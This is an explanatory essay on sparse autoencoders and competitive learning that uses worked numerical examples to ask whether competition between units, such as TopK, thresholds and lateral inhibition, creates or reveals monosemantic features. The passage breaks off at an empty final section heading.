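# Does competition between units in dictionary learning create clean features or find them?

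## What would it mean for a method to manufacture clean features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to describe the internal activity of a larger one. Like other dictionary learning methods, it finds a set of directions such that each data point is approximately the sum of a few of them. SAEs are a standard tool in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. They are appealing partly because a single SAE unit often appears to respond to one recognisable thing, such as text in Arabic script, whereas the neurons of the larger network frequently respond to several unrelated things. But an SAE allows only a few of its units to be active on any input, so the units compete, and this competition might make them cleaner than they would otherwise be. If it does, a clean unit is weaker evidence about the larger network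 than it seems.

### Activations and superposition

A language model converts each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. The numbers a layer produces are its activations. They form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Some layers apply a nonlinear function to each number separately, which distinguishes the individual axes from other directions in the space. Researchers call those axes neurons.

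Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A unit that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers one explanation. It supposes that each feature, meaning a property that the network represents, has its own direction in the space of activations. The activation vector is then the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. A space of 500 dimensions can hold at most 500 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, which is called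 superposition. This causes interference, because a reading taken along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present.

If few features are present at once, a suitable readout can remove most of the interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension. Each feature is absent (0) or present (1), independently of the other, and the network stores only the difference $h = f_1 - f_2$. The reading for the first feature is $h$ when $h$ is positive and zero otherwise, and the reading for the second is computed the same way from $-h$. Both readings are right unless both features are present, in which case $h$ is zero and so are the readings. If each feature is present on 1% of inputs, each reading accounts for about 99% of its feature's variation.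 A linear readout, which can only multiply $h$ by a number and add a constant, accounts for at most half, however rare the features are, so all of the gain comes from setting negative values to zero.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. If a network stores two features along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features do not overlap.

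### The sparse autoencoder and its measures

An SAE tries to undo superposition without any prior list of features. Its encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes one number for each of its units, or latents:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

Here ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero, $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets. The number $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up directions, one for each active latent:

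$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

The direction $d_i$ is the latent's atom. Training adjusts all of these quantities to lower the average, over many inputs, of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and the second is a penalty on total activity, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active. Atoms usually have a fixed length of one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty with no gain in sparsity, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every atom to compensate. Other SAEs replace the penalty with a limit, the best-known being TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero.

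The dictionary usually has many more atoms than the space it describes has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. When there are more atoms than dimensions, many different combinations of atoms add up to the same vector, so the sparsity rule, not reconstruction error alone, determines which combination is used. Competition therefore shapes the latents of every SAE, and calling them manufactured has to mean something more than that.

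Many papers use "feature" both for the property that a network represents and for the latent that supposedly matches it, which tends to hide the problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a latent is not automatically a feature. A feature must be a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal bearing on it.

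Researchers commonly judge an SAE by three numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active on an input, and for Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a lower L0 is better if all else is equal. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

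where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always returned the mean would score 0. The measure concerns only the sum of the atoms. Two dictionaries that cut the same vector into entirely different pieces can have the same explained variance.

The auto-interpretability score measures how well a written description of a latent matches its activations. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic procedure. A language model receives texts on which the latent is strongly active and texts on which it is not, and writes down what the active ones have in common. A language model then marks a set of texts for the presence of that concept, and the score is the agreement between these marks and the latent's activations. Those activations are the ones that remain after the competition, so if competition removed the latent's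 response to some unrelated kind of text, that response cannot lower the score.

We can test the claim that competition manufactures clean features once we specify what went wrong. Competition may have removed responses that a latent would otherwise show, drawn a boundary where none exists, or singled out a pattern that is present in the data but that the network doesn't use.

### Trimmed responses

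Suppose a latent's encoder produces 6 on Arabic text, 1.5 on Hebrew and 1.2 on Korean, and the sparsity rule keeps only the few largest values on each input. Other latents respond more strongly to Hebrew and Korean, so this latent's recorded activations are 6, 0 and 0, which makes it look monosemantic.

Whether that is a distortion depends on where the weak responses came from. They may be interference, caused by overlap between the direction for Arabic and the directions for the other two scripts. Removing them is then a correction, as setting the unwanted reading to zero was in the two-feature example. Or the network may represent something broader along this direction, such as how much a script differs from Latin, which would be high for Arabic and lower for Hebrew. In that case the rule has removed part of what the network represents. The recorded activations are identical in both cases,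 so examining them can't show which explanation is right.

An experimenter can test whether a method reveals features or manufactures them by using data whose features are known. Each vector in the data is a sparse sum of chosen directions plus some noise, and the experimenter trains an SAE on these vectors and compares its latents with the ground-truth features. A latent reveals a feature if its atom points along the feature's direction and its activation follows the feature's strength, including on inputs where the feature is weak. The order of the latents and the scale of their activations are arbitrary, so neither counts against a match. Direction and activation both need checking because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a decoder may read a feature's values accurately even when the data do not determine the directions that generated them.

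The experimenter must also let the features vary separately. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) observe in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that no method can separate two features that always occur together.

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model. A partial substitute is to test latents against a concept with a simple definition outside the model, such as Arabic script, which occupies fixed blocks of the Unicode character set. For such a concept, Bricken and colleagues distinguish specificity (when the latent is active, the concept is usually present) from sensitivity (when the concept is present, the latent is usually active). Trimming a latent's activations can raise specificity while lowering sensitivity, so high specificity alone is weak evidence that the latent was clean before trimming. Artificial data can show that a method recovers known features, but how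 far that result applies to a real network depends on how closely the network's activations resemble the artificial ones.

### Arbitrary boundaries

A latent can be perfectly selective even if its boundaries match none in the network. Suppose a latent is active on mentions of the years 1920 to 1935. If the network represents the year as a quantity that varies smoothly, nothing in the network changes abruptly at 1935, and the latent's edge is only where a neighbouring latent becomes active instead. Braun and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a large enough dictionary could give every data point its own atom. Each latent would then be as selective as possible, and together they would amount to a copy of the data.

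The relevant test is to retrain the dictionary with a different random start, data sample or dictionary size and see whether the boundary returns. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg give a theoretical reason to expect real boundaries to return. Suppose every activation vector is an exact sum of at most $K$ atoms from a set of $M$, the atoms are sufficiently distinct, and the data contain a rich enough variety of combinations. Then no other exact dictionary of comparable quality can describe every input with fewer than $K$ atoms, and an exact dictionary with fewer than $M$ atoms must use at least $2K$ of them on some input.

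In their illustration, a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day coins the single word "sidewalktree". That word is enough until the person has to describe a tree standing alone, which takes a second word for the missing sidewalk. With separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk", the lone tree would take only one. When data is varied enough, efficient descriptions of it tend to converge on the same parts.

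A feature that reappears on retraining may still be an artefact of the method. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, warn that recurrence across runs does not validate a latent's meaning. Suppose two units divide points spread evenly along a line so as to minimise squared distance. The boundary falls at the midpoint every time, although the data have no division there. With three units, the boundaries move to one third and two thirds of the way along. Retraining from a new random start would never expose this artefact, but changing the dictionary size does. A division that disappears when the size changes may still be real, though, because a dictionary that is too small can miss it.

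### Unused patterns

The remaining possibility is that a latent matches something real in the data that the network doesn't use. Activations are computed from text, so they contain traces of regularities in the text whether or not any later layer responds to those traces. Bricken and colleagues concede that their latents could in theory reflect "structure in the training data alone, without any relevance to the network's function". The training objective does little to prevent this, because it weights a pattern by how much it contributes to squared error, which Braun and colleagues argue may correlate poorly with how much the pattern matters to the network's output.

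Here "revealed" requires an effect on behaviour. The usual test is to remove one latent's contribution, replacing $x$ with $x - z_i d_i$, and let the network continue from there. Substituting the SAE's whole reconstruction would be a worse test, because the output would then also reflect everything that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Barez and colleagues list three things to look for:

- necessity, meaning that the concept disappears from the output when the latent's contribution does;
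- sufficiency, meaning that activating the latent alone produces the behaviour;
- specificity, meaning that the effect is confined to the concept in question.

An ordinary SAE never sees the network's output during training, which makes a predicted effect on that output fairly independent evidence.

Interventions can mislead, however. If the network carries the same information along several routes, removing one may change nothing even though the network was using it. An intervention may also work for the wrong reason. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a direction made of two components, one that tracks a concept but has no path to the output, and one that can alter the output but is normally inactive. Transferring values along that direction changes the network's answer through a route the network doesn't normally use.

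None of these tests can replace another. For example, pushing the activations along the atom of the 1920-to-1935 latent might well make the model write about the interwar years, because the direction lies within a range that the network uses. Even then, the boundary at 1935 would be just as arbitrary.

### Competition in the tool and competition in the network

The competition discussed so far takes place inside the SAE. Researchers usually train an SAE on a finished network and leave the network's weights fixed. Lowering the limit from 64 active latents to 32 therefore changes the SAE's description of the network without changing what the network computes.

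Competition can also be part of the network. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) replaced the usual activation function in some layers of a language model with one that multiplies each neuron's value by its share in a softmax. A softmax turns a list of numbers into proportions and strongly favours the largest. The values (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A single large value, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), barely changes, while evenly spread values, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), shrink to a quarter of their size. The rest of the network then works with the altered values. If a neuron in such a network is clean, that is a fact about the network, but we may learn little from it about a network trained without the competition.

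As *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) notes, sparse dictionary learning began as a model of biological neurons, in which the neurons were the sparse components underlying natural images. Interpretability researchers use the same mathematics but treat a network's neurons as the data and look for sparse components behind them.

Even winner-take-all competition, which leaves only the most strongly driven unit active, does not guarantee monosemantic neurons in a network. Bricken and colleagues consider a neuron that is either on or off and four equally common features, of which exactly one is present at a time and each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron is on only for the first feature, the average cross-entropy loss (the standard measure of error for language models) is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, or about 0.82. If it is on for the first two, the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The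 polysemantic neuron therefore predicts better, even without superposition. Squared error, the loss that SAEs use, does not necessarily create the same incentive, so the same kind of competition can have different results in a network and in a tool that describes it.

Some recent methods make it harder to distinguish finding features from creating them. Barez and colleagues describe work that keeps an SAE fixed and fine-tunes the language model so that its activations have to be sparse combinations of the SAE's atoms. This turns the dictionary from a description of the network into a constraint on it.

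## Where does competition enter a sparse autoencoder?

SAEs differ mainly in the rule that determines which latents are active. Some rules compare the latents with one another on every input. Others treat each latent separately, so any competition happens earlier, during training. Latents compete at inference, meaning whenever the SAE processes an input, if one latent's activation can change when the encoder's values for the other latents change but its own value stays fixed.

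A dictionary of two atoms, $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, is enough to show the difference. Both have length one, and their dot product, or overlap, is 0.8. One input is a mixture of two features, $x = 0.6\,d_1 + 0.4\,d_2 = (0.92, 0.24)$. The other contains only the first feature, $x = d_1$. Suppose for now that the encoder uses the atoms as its weights. Each latent then receives the dot product of the input with its own atom, called its drive $u_i$. The drives are 0.92 and 0.88 for the mixture, and 1 and 0.8 for $d_1$ alone. The second latent's drive is nearly the same in both cases, although only the mixture contains its feature.

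### The shared reconstruction error

All SAEs have one source of competition in common. With atoms of length one, the squared error of the reconstruction expands to

$$\lVert x \rVert^2 - 2\sum_i z_i\,(x \cdot d_i) + \sum_i z_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} z_i z_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The last term is the only one that involves two latents at once. When two atoms overlap positively, activating both adds their common part twice, and the error rises. When they are perpendicular, the term is zero and the latents have no effect on each other. For given activations of the other latents, the error is lowest at

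$$z_i = x \cdot d_i - \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

or at zero if this is negative. In other words, a latent should respond only to the part of its drive that the other active latents do not account for. Statisticians call this explaining away. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, illustrate it with a wet lawn, which could be due to rain or to a sprinkler. A wet roof makes rain more likely, and the sprinkler becomes less likely as a result, although the evidence from the lawn itself is unchanged.

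An ordinary SAE computes its activations in a single pass, without this subtraction. But training can build a fixed version of it into the encoder, because the encoder's weights need not equal the atoms. In the example, encoder weights of $(1, -1.33)$ and $(0, 1.67)$ give 0.6 and 0.4 for the mixture, and 1 and 0 for $d_1$ alone. These latents do not compete at inference. They are clean because the shared error penalised every weight setting that counted the overlap twice during training. This solution is available because the example has only as many atoms as dimensions, whereas SAEs are meant for cases with more atoms than dimensions.

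### Thresholds: ReLU and JumpReLU

The ReLU encoder, trained with the penalty on total activity (an L1 penalty), treats each latent separately:

$$z_i = \max(0,\; u_i + c_i)$$

where $c_i$ is a learned offset. With the atoms as encoder weights and no offset, the drives pass through unchanged. On $d_1$ alone both latents are active, the second one wrongly, and the reconstruction misses the input by a distance of 0.8.

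An offset of $-0.8$ would remove the false response, but it would also remove the true response to any input weaker than $0.8$, such as $0.5\,d_2$, and reduce the remaining activations. The penalty has a similar effect. It biases all positive activations towards zero, including correct ones, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*.

JumpReLU avoids the shrinkage by leaving an activation alone if it reaches a learned threshold $\theta_i$ and removing it otherwise:

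$$z_i = u_i \ \text{ if } u_i \ge \theta_i, \qquad z_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Training usually penalises the number of active latents rather than their total activity. A threshold of 0.85 correctly gives 1 and 0 for $d_1$ alone. It also correctly leaves both latents active for the mixture, although their values of 0.92 and 0.88 are too high. But for an input twice as strong, $2\,d_1$, the drives are 2 and 1.6, so both exceed the threshold and the second latent is wrongly active again. That latent should be off because the first already accounts for its drive, whereas the threshold depends only on the drive's strength.

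Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show how these encoders relate to the subtraction above. A standard method for finding a sparse code starts with every activation at zero and improves the code step by step. Each step subtracts the current reconstruction from the input, uses the difference to adjust the activations, and applies a sparsity rule. At the first step the reconstruction is zero, so the result is the drives with the rule applied. The usual SAE encoder performs only this first step, except that it can learn its own weights, so it stops just before overlapping latents would begin to inhibit one another. A penalty on total activity leads to ReLU with an offset, a penalty on the number of active latents leads to JumpReLU, and a strict limit on that number leads to TopK.

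### Rankings: TopK and BatchTopK

TopK does compare latents at inference:

$$z_i = \max(0, u_i) \ \text{ if } u_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest}, \qquad z_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

With $k = 1$, the rule gives 1 and 0 for $d_1$ alone, which removes the false response. For the mixture it gives 0.92 and 0, so it removes a true response and the reconstruction misses the input by 0.24. With $k = 2$, the mixture keeps both latents, but the false response to $d_1$ alone returns. No single $k$ is right for both inputs, at least with this encoder.

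The ranking also doesn't account for overlap between atoms. If a third latent had a drive of 0.5 and an atom perpendicular to the other two, top-1 would still set it to zero, even though its activity wouldn't double-count anything.

Gao and colleagues found that this competition makes latents easier to describe. They compared TopK and ReLU SAEs of the same size and similar L0 on GPT-2 small. For each latent, they built a description from short token patterns in some of the texts that activated it and tested the description on other texts. The descriptions covered more than 1.5 times as large a share of activations for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly lower precision. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. That is plausible, but removing weak true activations would also make latents easier to describe.

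BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, keeping the $Bk$ largest activations across $B$ inputs. Some inputs can therefore have more active latents than others, and during training an input can lose an activation because of unrelated text in the same batch. If the batch consists of the two example inputs, the four drives are 1, 0.92, 0.88 and 0.8. Keeping the three largest gives the right latents for both inputs, but keeping only two drops the true response of 0.88, because a latent on the other input has a larger value.

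This competition stops once training ends. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) describes how training keeps a running estimate of the cut-off, which the finished SAE applies as a fixed threshold. A BatchTopK SAE in use therefore behaves like a JumpReLU SAE, with no comparison between latents.

### One winner and vector quantization

Top-1 has a simpler relative in which the winning latent always has an activation of one. The reconstruction is then just the winner's atom, and the squared error is

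$$\lVert x - d_i \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2\,x \cdot d_i + \lVert d_i \rVert^2$$

The best winner is the atom nearest to the input. If all atoms have the same length, this is also the atom with the largest dot product with the input. If their lengths differ, adding an offset of $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert d_i \rVert^2$ to each dot product in the encoder gives the nearest atom the highest score. Replacing every data point with the nearest entry on a fixed list is called vector quantization. Training moves each atom to the average of the inputs it wins. This is k-means clustering, and classical winner-take-all learning follows much the same procedure.

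In the example, the mixture lies 0.25 from $d_1$ and 0.38 from $d_2$, so the method assigns it to $d_1$ and cannot record that a second feature was present. Letting the winner's activation vary, as top-1 does, reduces the error only to 0.24. It also makes the latents divide up ranges of direction instead of regions of the space.

Such latents can look very clean. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, cite an earlier study of an image-recognition network in which k-means scored higher than SAEs on quantitative interpretability measures. Gao and colleagues note that a top-1 SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct its data perfectly by spreading atoms densely over the whole space, but would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

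### Inhibition by overlap

Two older methods apply the subtraction that one-pass encoders leave out. Matching pursuit picks the atom with the largest dot product, subtracts that atom's contribution from the input, and repeats on the remainder. On the mixture it first picks $d_1$ with an activation of 0.92, which leaves $(0, 0.24)$. The second latent's drive falls from 0.88 to 0.144, since most of it came from the part that the two atoms share. After two picks the activations are 0.92 and 0.144, and the first still includes the shared part. Orthogonal matching pursuit corrects this by recalculating all the chosen activations together after each pick, and it gives exactly 0.6 and 0.4.

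In the locally competitive algorithm, which Rozell and colleagues published in 2008, all the latents inhibit one another simultaneously. Each has an internal state $v_i$ that changes over time:

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} \propto x \cdot d_i - v_i - \sum_{j \neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, z_j, \qquad z_i = \max(0,\; v_i - \theta)$$

The drive raises a latent's state, while every other active latent lowers it in proportion to that other latent's activation and the overlap between the two atoms. Perpendicular atoms have no overlap, so their latents do not affect each other.

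With $\theta = 0$, the activations for the mixture must satisfy $z_1 = 0.92 - 0.8\,z_2$ and $z_2 = 0.88 - 0.8\,z_1$, and the only solution is $z_1 = 0.6$ and $z_2 = 0.4$. If each step moves the states halfway to their targets, the activations go from zero to 0.46 and 0.44, then to about 0.51 and 0.48, and then slowly approach the solution. For $d_1$ alone, the first latent settles at 1, and its inhibition of 0.8 exactly cancels the second latent's drive, so the second settles at 0. The algorithm finds the correct activations for both inputs without fixing the number of active latents in advance.

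The table gives the results of all these rules, with the atoms as encoder weights.

| Rule | Mixture (true values 0.6, 0.4) | $d_1$ alone (true values 1, 0) | Competition at inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no offset | 0.92, 0.88 | 1, 0.8 | none |
| JumpReLU, or BatchTopK after training, with threshold 0.85 | 0.92, 0.88 | 1, 0 | none |
| TopK, $k = 1$ | 0.92, 0 | 1, 0 | by rank |
| TopK, $k = 2$ | 0.92, 0.88 | 1, 0.8 | by rank |
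| Matching pursuit, two picks | 0.92, 0.14 | 1, 0 | by what earlier picks leave over |
| Locally competitive algorithm, $\theta = 0$ | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0 | by overlap |

But the result depends on the threshold $\theta$. When $\theta$ is half of the penalty weight $\lambda$, the algorithm settles at the code that minimises the SAE's loss for a given dictionary. A threshold of 0.1 lowers the mixture's activations to about 0.54 and 0.34. At 0.72 or above, the second latent is inactive and the outcome is winner-take-all again. So if the penalty is large enough, inhibition by overlap can also remove a true response.

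Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives the same algorithm by starting from the dictionary learning loss. The conditions that an optimal code must satisfy lead to a ReLU combined with exactly this pattern of inhibition. Competition by overlap therefore follows from the goal of reconstructing inputs accurately with few active latents, and an encoder without it only approximates the optimal code.

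### The amortisation gap

Iterative methods solve a new optimisation problem for every input. An SAE instead uses an encoder, trained once, to predict the solution in a single pass, which is called amortised inference. This approximation may produce a worse code than optimisation would have found with the same atoms, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference the amortisation gap.

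O'Neill and colleagues prove that the gap cannot be zero in general. Their theorem covers $N$ features in a space of $M$ dimensions, where $M$ is smaller than $N$ and up to $K$ features are present at once, with $K$ at least two. Sparse recovery is possible in principle under the theorem's conditions, but an encoder that multiplies by a matrix and then applies a fixed nonlinear function must still fail on some inputs, essentially because its drives can vary in only $M$ independent ways.

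Adding a third atom, $d_3 = (0, 1)$, to the example shows the difficulty. In the exact code with the lowest total activity, an input $(x_1, x_2)$ whose direction lies between $d_1$ and $d_2$ uses those two atoms, and the second latent's activation is $x_2 / 0.6$. An input between $d_2$ and $d_3$ uses those two instead, and the second latent's activation is $x_1 / 0.8$. A ReLU latent computes only one weighted sum of the coordinates, so it cannot match both formulas. TopK can switch the latent off by comparing it with the others, but any value it keeps still comes from one weighted sum, so it fails too.

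Vafaii and colleagues prove a related result for noisy data in which each feature is either present or absent. If a feature's atom is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other atom, no function of a single weighted sum gives the correct probability that the feature is present. Their theorem covers ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold, but not TopK, where a latent's activity depends on all the other drives.

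Dorrell notes some exceptions. A plain SAE is exact when the atoms are perpendicular, and giving the encoder weights separate from the atoms is enough in some further cases, such as when no two atoms overlap positively. O'Neill and colleagues stress that their theorem is about all possible sparse combinations, so a one-pass encoder may do well on data that contain only some of them.

The size of the gap in practice depends on what one measures. On artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three present at a time, O'Neill and colleagues found that iterative sparse coding matched the true activations more than 10% better than an SAE did. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on the language models Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B in which orthogonal matching pursuit replaced the trained encoder while the dictionary stayed fixed. The test scored how well the language model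 predicted text from the reconstructed activations, with 1 meaning no loss. For the most compressed dictionary, the change raised the score by 0.073 on Qwen and 0.118 on Llama. It also cut the speed from about 1.8 million tokens per second to 13,000.

Reconstruction from the same atoms can improve even if those atoms are wrong. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes the gap as a structured error that is largest when features are correlated or form a hierarchy. But according to Vafaii and colleagues' summary of that paper's controlled experiments, iterative inference on an SAE's learned dictionary did not close the difference in feature recovery, and the dictionary was the bottleneck. The encoder may still contribute to the problem, since its errors during training affect which atoms the SAE learns. Vafaii and colleagues trained a dictionary with inhibition between latents from the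 start. When they removed the inhibition, recovery of the known features worsened as the features overlapped more. When they left only the excitatory interactions, nearly every latent was active at once.

Even perfect inference can misidentify the features in an input. In the dictionary of three atoms, suppose the true input is $d_1 + d_3 = (1, 1)$. The code that reconstructs it with the lowest total activity is $1.25\,d_2 + 0.25\,d_3$, with a total of 1.5 compared with 2 for the true code. Ideal competition would therefore turn off the first feature and activate the second, which is absent from the input. The amortisation gap measures the distance from the code that minimises the loss, and that code matches the true one only under conditions that have to come from recovery theory.

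In one comparison on a language model, stronger competition between latents did not raise their median interpretability score. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on the same layer of GPT-2 small: an SAE with the usual encoder, one with an additional hidden layer in its encoder, and one that used the locally competitive algorithm. They scored 500 latents from each for auto-interpretability. The locally competitive latents were sparser, with about 19 active per token against 36 for the usual SAE, but the median score was about 0.6 for both. The dictionary with the additional hidden layer scored 0.83.

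This is weak evidence against a simple link between explicit competition and apparent cleanness. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tuned the locally competitive version well, and it had the highest reconstruction error of the three. The deeper encoder's high score is also ambiguous. A hidden layer can learn to discount overlap, which would make the latents more accurate, but it can also compute properties that the language model never computes. That worry led Bricken and colleagues to prefer a simple encoder.

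### The geometry that each rule assumes

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) ask in *Projecting Assumptions* what data must look like for each rule to produce monosemantic latents. For a latent to respond to only one concept, the region of activation space where it is active must match the region that the concept occupies. A rule that permits only certain shapes of region therefore works only for concepts with those shapes.

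A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active for all inputs on one side of a flat boundary, so these rules suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from all the others. If there are no offsets, a TopK latent is active in a union of pyramids with their tips at the origin, so TopK suits concepts that differ in direction. TopK also suits concepts that all need the same number of latents, because $k$ is the same for every input.

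In the two-atom example, top-1 assigns an input to $d_1$ if its direction is less than 18.4 degrees from that atom, which is half the angle between the two atoms. The mixture is 14.6 degrees from $d_1$, so top-1 assigns it to $d_1$. This boundary depends only on the positions of the atoms. Under the locally competitive algorithm with a zero threshold, both latents are active for every direction between the two atoms, and each becomes inactive only where its contribution would have to be negative.

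Hindupur and colleagues tested their account on artificial clusters that represented concepts. In the first experiment, the clusters lay in a plane at different distances from the origin, so a flat boundary could isolate some but not others. They scored each latent by F1, which combines specificity and sensitivity. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored a perfect 1 on a separable cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK latents scored similarly on both, but not especially well on either, so TopK's more flexible regions helped less than the theory might suggest.

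The second experiment used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions of internal variation. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variation only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension, while ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for more complex clusters. Several recent designs are meant to give TopK the same flexibility. In SoftSAE, for example, a small network predicts a separate $k$ for each input. That would allow one winner for $d_1$ alone and two for the mixture, although the encoder would still have to compute the correct values.

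Hindupur and colleagues also built an SAE, SpaDE, for the kind of data they had generated. It computes the distance from the input to a set of learned points and converts the distances into activations that are never negative and add up to one, so one latent can increase only if others decrease. Its best latents scored a perfect 1 on both the separable and the inseparable cluster. They also had the highest scores for all ten object classes on activations from DINOv2, an image model.

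These results support the claim that different rules find different things in the same data. They are less informative about superposition, because the concepts in the experiments were mutually exclusive, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge. If only one concept can be present at a time, every input resembles the case of $d_1$ alone, and there is no true second response for strong competition to remove. SpaDE's codes also divided one of the artificial concepts into two groups, a division the experimenters had not put in.

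## What do competitive learning and Kohonen maps do to data without clusters?

SpaDE's unplanned division of a concept has an older counterpart in competitive learning, the classical form of winner-take-all training, which predates SAEs by decades. Each unit has a weight vector $w_i$ in the same space as the data, and only the unit nearest to the input $x$ wins and learns:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \varepsilon\,(x - w_i)$$

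With a step size $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the winner moves 1% of the way towards the input. Once each unit is at the average of the inputs it wins, these moves cancel out over many inputs, as in k-means. This can happen whether or not the data fall into groups.

### Four units on an evenly filled line

Suppose the data are times of day, scaled to between 0 and 1 and spread evenly. Four units settle at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. The boundary between two neighbouring units lies halfway between them, and each unit lies in the middle of its interval, so all four intervals have the same width.

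The edge at 6 a.m. between the night and morning units is as arbitrary as the edge at 1935 in the interwar latent example, since times just before and just after it are equally common. The units still look monosemantic, because each responds without exception to one period (night, morning, afternoon or evening), and a language model could easily describe it.

The quality of the fit doesn't reveal the lack of clusters either. Data spread evenly over an interval of width $L$ have a variance of $L^2/12$, which is 1/12 for the whole unit interval and 1/192 within each quarter, so the four units explain 93.75% of the variance. In general, $K$ units explain a fraction $1 - 1/K^2$. Eight units explain 98.4%, although the eight groups are no more real than the four.

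Now suppose the data form four equally large clusters, each 0.04 wide, with centres at 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. From a good starting point, the same rule places one unit at each centre and explains 99.9% of the variance. From a bad starting point, it can settle with units at 0.2, 0.6, 0.89 and 0.91. The unit at 0.2 covers the first two clusters, and the units at 0.89 and 0.91 split the last one. Learning doesn't correct this, because each unit is already at the average of the inputs it wins. This wrong division still explains 94.4% of the variance, slightly more than four units explain on the evenly spread data.

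Comparing scores across different numbers of units is more informative than any single score. For each number of units, the table gives the share of variance that the best arrangement leaves unexplained.

| Units | Evenly spread data | Four clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 17.8% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 0.14% |
| 5 | 4% | 0.12% |

On the evenly spread data, the remainder shrinks smoothly as units are added. With real clusters, it falls almost fortyfold between three units and four, then barely changes. Gaps in the data at the boundaries also distinguish true clusters from evenly spread data.

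### Orientation cells in a model of the cortex

Competitive learning grew out of attempts to explain how the brain acquires selective neurons. *Self-Organization of Orientation Sensitive Cells in the Striate Cortex* (von der Malsburg, 1973) models the visual cortex with 169 excitatory cells, 169 inhibitory cells and a "retina" of 19 input fibres. Every fibre connects to every excitatory cell, at first with random strength. The inputs are nine bars of light at different orientations, each activating seven fibres. An active cell excites its immediate neighbours and, through the inhibitory cells, suppresses cells slightly farther away. After each bar, the connections from active fibres to active cells grow. The model then rescales each cell's connections to restore their total strength, so some connections grow only if others shrink.

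Before training, 70 of the 169 excitatory cells responded to two or more separate ranges of orientation. That number fell to 8 after 20 rounds of all nine bars and to 1 after 100 rounds. The number of cells that responded to a single range rose from 87 to 147.

Some of this cleanness came from inhibition rather than learning. When von der Malsburg examined the cells' excitation without subtracting the inhibition, he found that 20 cells were also excited by a second range of orientations, which inhibition kept out of their output. He could see these trimmed responses because the simulation gave access to the excitation both with and without inhibition.

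Before any learning, when the connections were random, half of the cells (87) already had a single range, because bars at similar orientations share fibres and so tend to excite the same cells. Training then made the cells clean but not very narrow. Only 8 ended up responding to a single bar, while 107 responded to two or three neighbouring ones. Since orientation varies continuously, such a range is more like the "morning" interval than a cluster.

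### The number of units and the choice of categories

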